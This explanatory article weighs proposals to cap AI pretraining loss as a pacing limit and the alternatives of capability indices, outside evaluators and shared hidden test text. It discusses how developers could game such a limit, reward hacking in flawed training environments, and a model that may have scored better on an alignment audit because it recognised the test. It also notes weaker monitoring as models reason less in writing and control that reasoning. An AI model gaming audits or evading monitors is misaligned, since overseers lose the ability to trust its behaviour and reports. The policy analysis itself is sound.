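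This is a decisive argument against using loss as the only limit, but it is weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, which also calls for other measurements. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself raised: progress outside pretraining, comparing companies, connecting loss to tests that people can act on, and not knowing how low loss can go.

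Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think the omission could matter a great deal. They find it plausible that further training could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build more capable successors despite the limit.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model will do with its abilities. O’Shei would instead test whether models complete tasks, respect restrictions on their access and behave safely in isolated environments. Those tests relate more directly to the harm a limit should prevent, but they require harnesses and scoring rules, which measuring loss does not.

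### How a company could make its loss look worse

A limit on loss would give developers a reason to report a higher value, reversing their usual incentive to look capable. 机器之心 lists several methods that Kaplan thinks could raise the loss without weakening the finished model. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, use a method that doesn't predict one token at a time, or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format. A developer can have ordinary technical reasons for any of these choices, without intending to cheat.

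A simple case shows why this could take little effort. Suppose Alder's model gives its top-ranked next token a probability of 90% and the only alternative 10%, and the top-ranked token is right nine times in ten. Its average loss is 0.33. Alder then changes the model's final calculation so that the probabilities become 75% and 25%, which raises the loss to 0.40. When customers use the model, Alder lowers the temperature to restore the original probabilities, so the product is unchanged. An auditor could catch this by measuring the loss at several temperatures, but changes made during training would be harder to reverse.

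*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy.

Kaplan argues that developers would find it harder to lower a capability index. Customers pay for a model that can write software, not for low pretraining loss. To lower the index, a company would have to make its product worse or report false results, which auditors have a better chance of noticing.

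A company can greatly change a model's score through its choice of setup. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter than with the standard harness, so a developer that wanted a low score could report results from a poor setup and sell the product with a better one. Outsiders can repeat the test on a released model, but developers rarely let them measure the loss of the underlying pretrained model.

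Larsen and colleagues agree that developers could game loss. In their deliberately silly example, a capable model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one. Auditors would notice that at once, but in subtler cases they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. They might also be unable to tell whether a new training objective was an attempt to evade the limit or a real improvement. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because loss is at least a concrete quantity.

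### Would a limit push developers toward something riskier?

If developers can't improve pretraining, they may work harder on reinforcement learning. Kaplan fears that they would apply it very heavily to smaller pretrained models, or move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage to avoid the limit. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks with automatic rewards. A mistake in one reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic said faulty environments had contributed to some recent incidents.

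Kaplan also published results from an automated audit of four Claude models that had entered the later stage of training together. The audit scored misaligned behaviour, so lower scores are better. From the weakest pretrained model to the strongest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

These four scores fit Kaplan's view that stronger pretrained models learn good behaviour more easily, but they are weak evidence for it. They come from one round of training at one company, Anthropic, which made the measurements itself. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit.

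OpenAI has the opposite worry. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this evidence and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he argues that the models used as monitors will improve too, and he considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater risk. The published evidence doesn't settle which company is right.

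A pause in pretraining would also leave developers free to keep improving their methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among Anthropic's concerns. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress that companies have discovered but not yet used. If a company broke the limit, or everyone agreed to lift it, capabilities could jump quickly. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on training methods as well, but they support Pachocki's proposal because a temporary delay still gives people more time to prepare.

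### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements. According to 机器之心, developers would track a general capability index after training, models' ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that research still involves people. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving embedded outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they could test unreleased models. Kaplan also supports an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should wait some days after training a new model before using it for research on AI capabilities.

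This covers more of the risk than loss alone, but it would also depend on more fixed inputs. Errors in the answer keys and setups of Anthropic's mostly private benchmarks would affect any limit based on its index. Anthropic already used the index in its safety-policy evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in public ones. That is reasonable for a chart, but a binding limit would need to apply the same rule to every company's models.

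Neither loss nor Epoch AI's index has natural units. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that equal steps in loss are not equal steps in capability, and that the index's spacing depends on modelling assumptions. A limit needs only one point on a scale, but someone still has to decide what that point means. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

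### What would a shared measurement need?

A limit that binds several companies needs more than a formula. People have proposed some of the necessary parts, mostly in outline:

| Requirement | What people have proposed |
|---|---|
| A common hidden text | Larsen and colleagues suggest that a third party make a shared dataset |
| A common procedure | Pachocki calls for common ways to test models |
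| Outside measurement | Larsen and colleagues want a third party to judge compliance; Kaplan supports embedded evaluators; Pachocki wants developers to check each other's safety claims |
| Rules for revision | Larsen and colleagues expect people to amend the standard over time, but give no procedure |

Larsen and colleagues think the dataset would be fairly easy to make, but keeping it hidden may be harder. The text must be new to every company's models, which rules out ordinary web pages and code from any of the companies. A third party could buy private documents, as Scale AI bought code from start-ups for SWE-Bench Pro. The choice of text would still favour some developers over others. For example, a developer that had trained less on computer code would have a higher loss on a code-heavy text, and so more room under the limit, even if its model was just as capable in other ways.

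A common procedure would have to fix the unit of text, how much earlier text the model sees, and when in training to measure. It would also have to define pretraining, since developers can mix it with later training. Measuring at several points in training, including the finished model, would make it harder for developers to gain by choosing a convenient one.

Outside measurement is especially important because the pretrained model is usually private. An outside evaluator working inside the company could run the model on the hidden text and publish the loss without publishing the model. The company's staff should not see the text, because they could train on it or adjust its format. The evaluator would also need the training records to check that the company went on to use the model that was measured. Rival companies might help by checking each other, since each has a reason to expose another's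 evasion, but all of them would benefit from a lenient rule.

Replacing the text has received the least attention, although the text will eventually leak or go out of date. Suppose the limit is 0.75 on the original text, and three older models that scored 0.82, 0.79 and 0.76 on it score 0.92, 0.89 and 0.86 on its replacement. The equivalent limit on the new text is about 0.85, provided that the difference stays the same for stronger models. Keeping the number at 0.75 would loosen the limit considerably, even if nobody intended it. Developers would need to preserve some old pretrained models for this comparison, and agree on who sets the new limit before they know which company it will affect.
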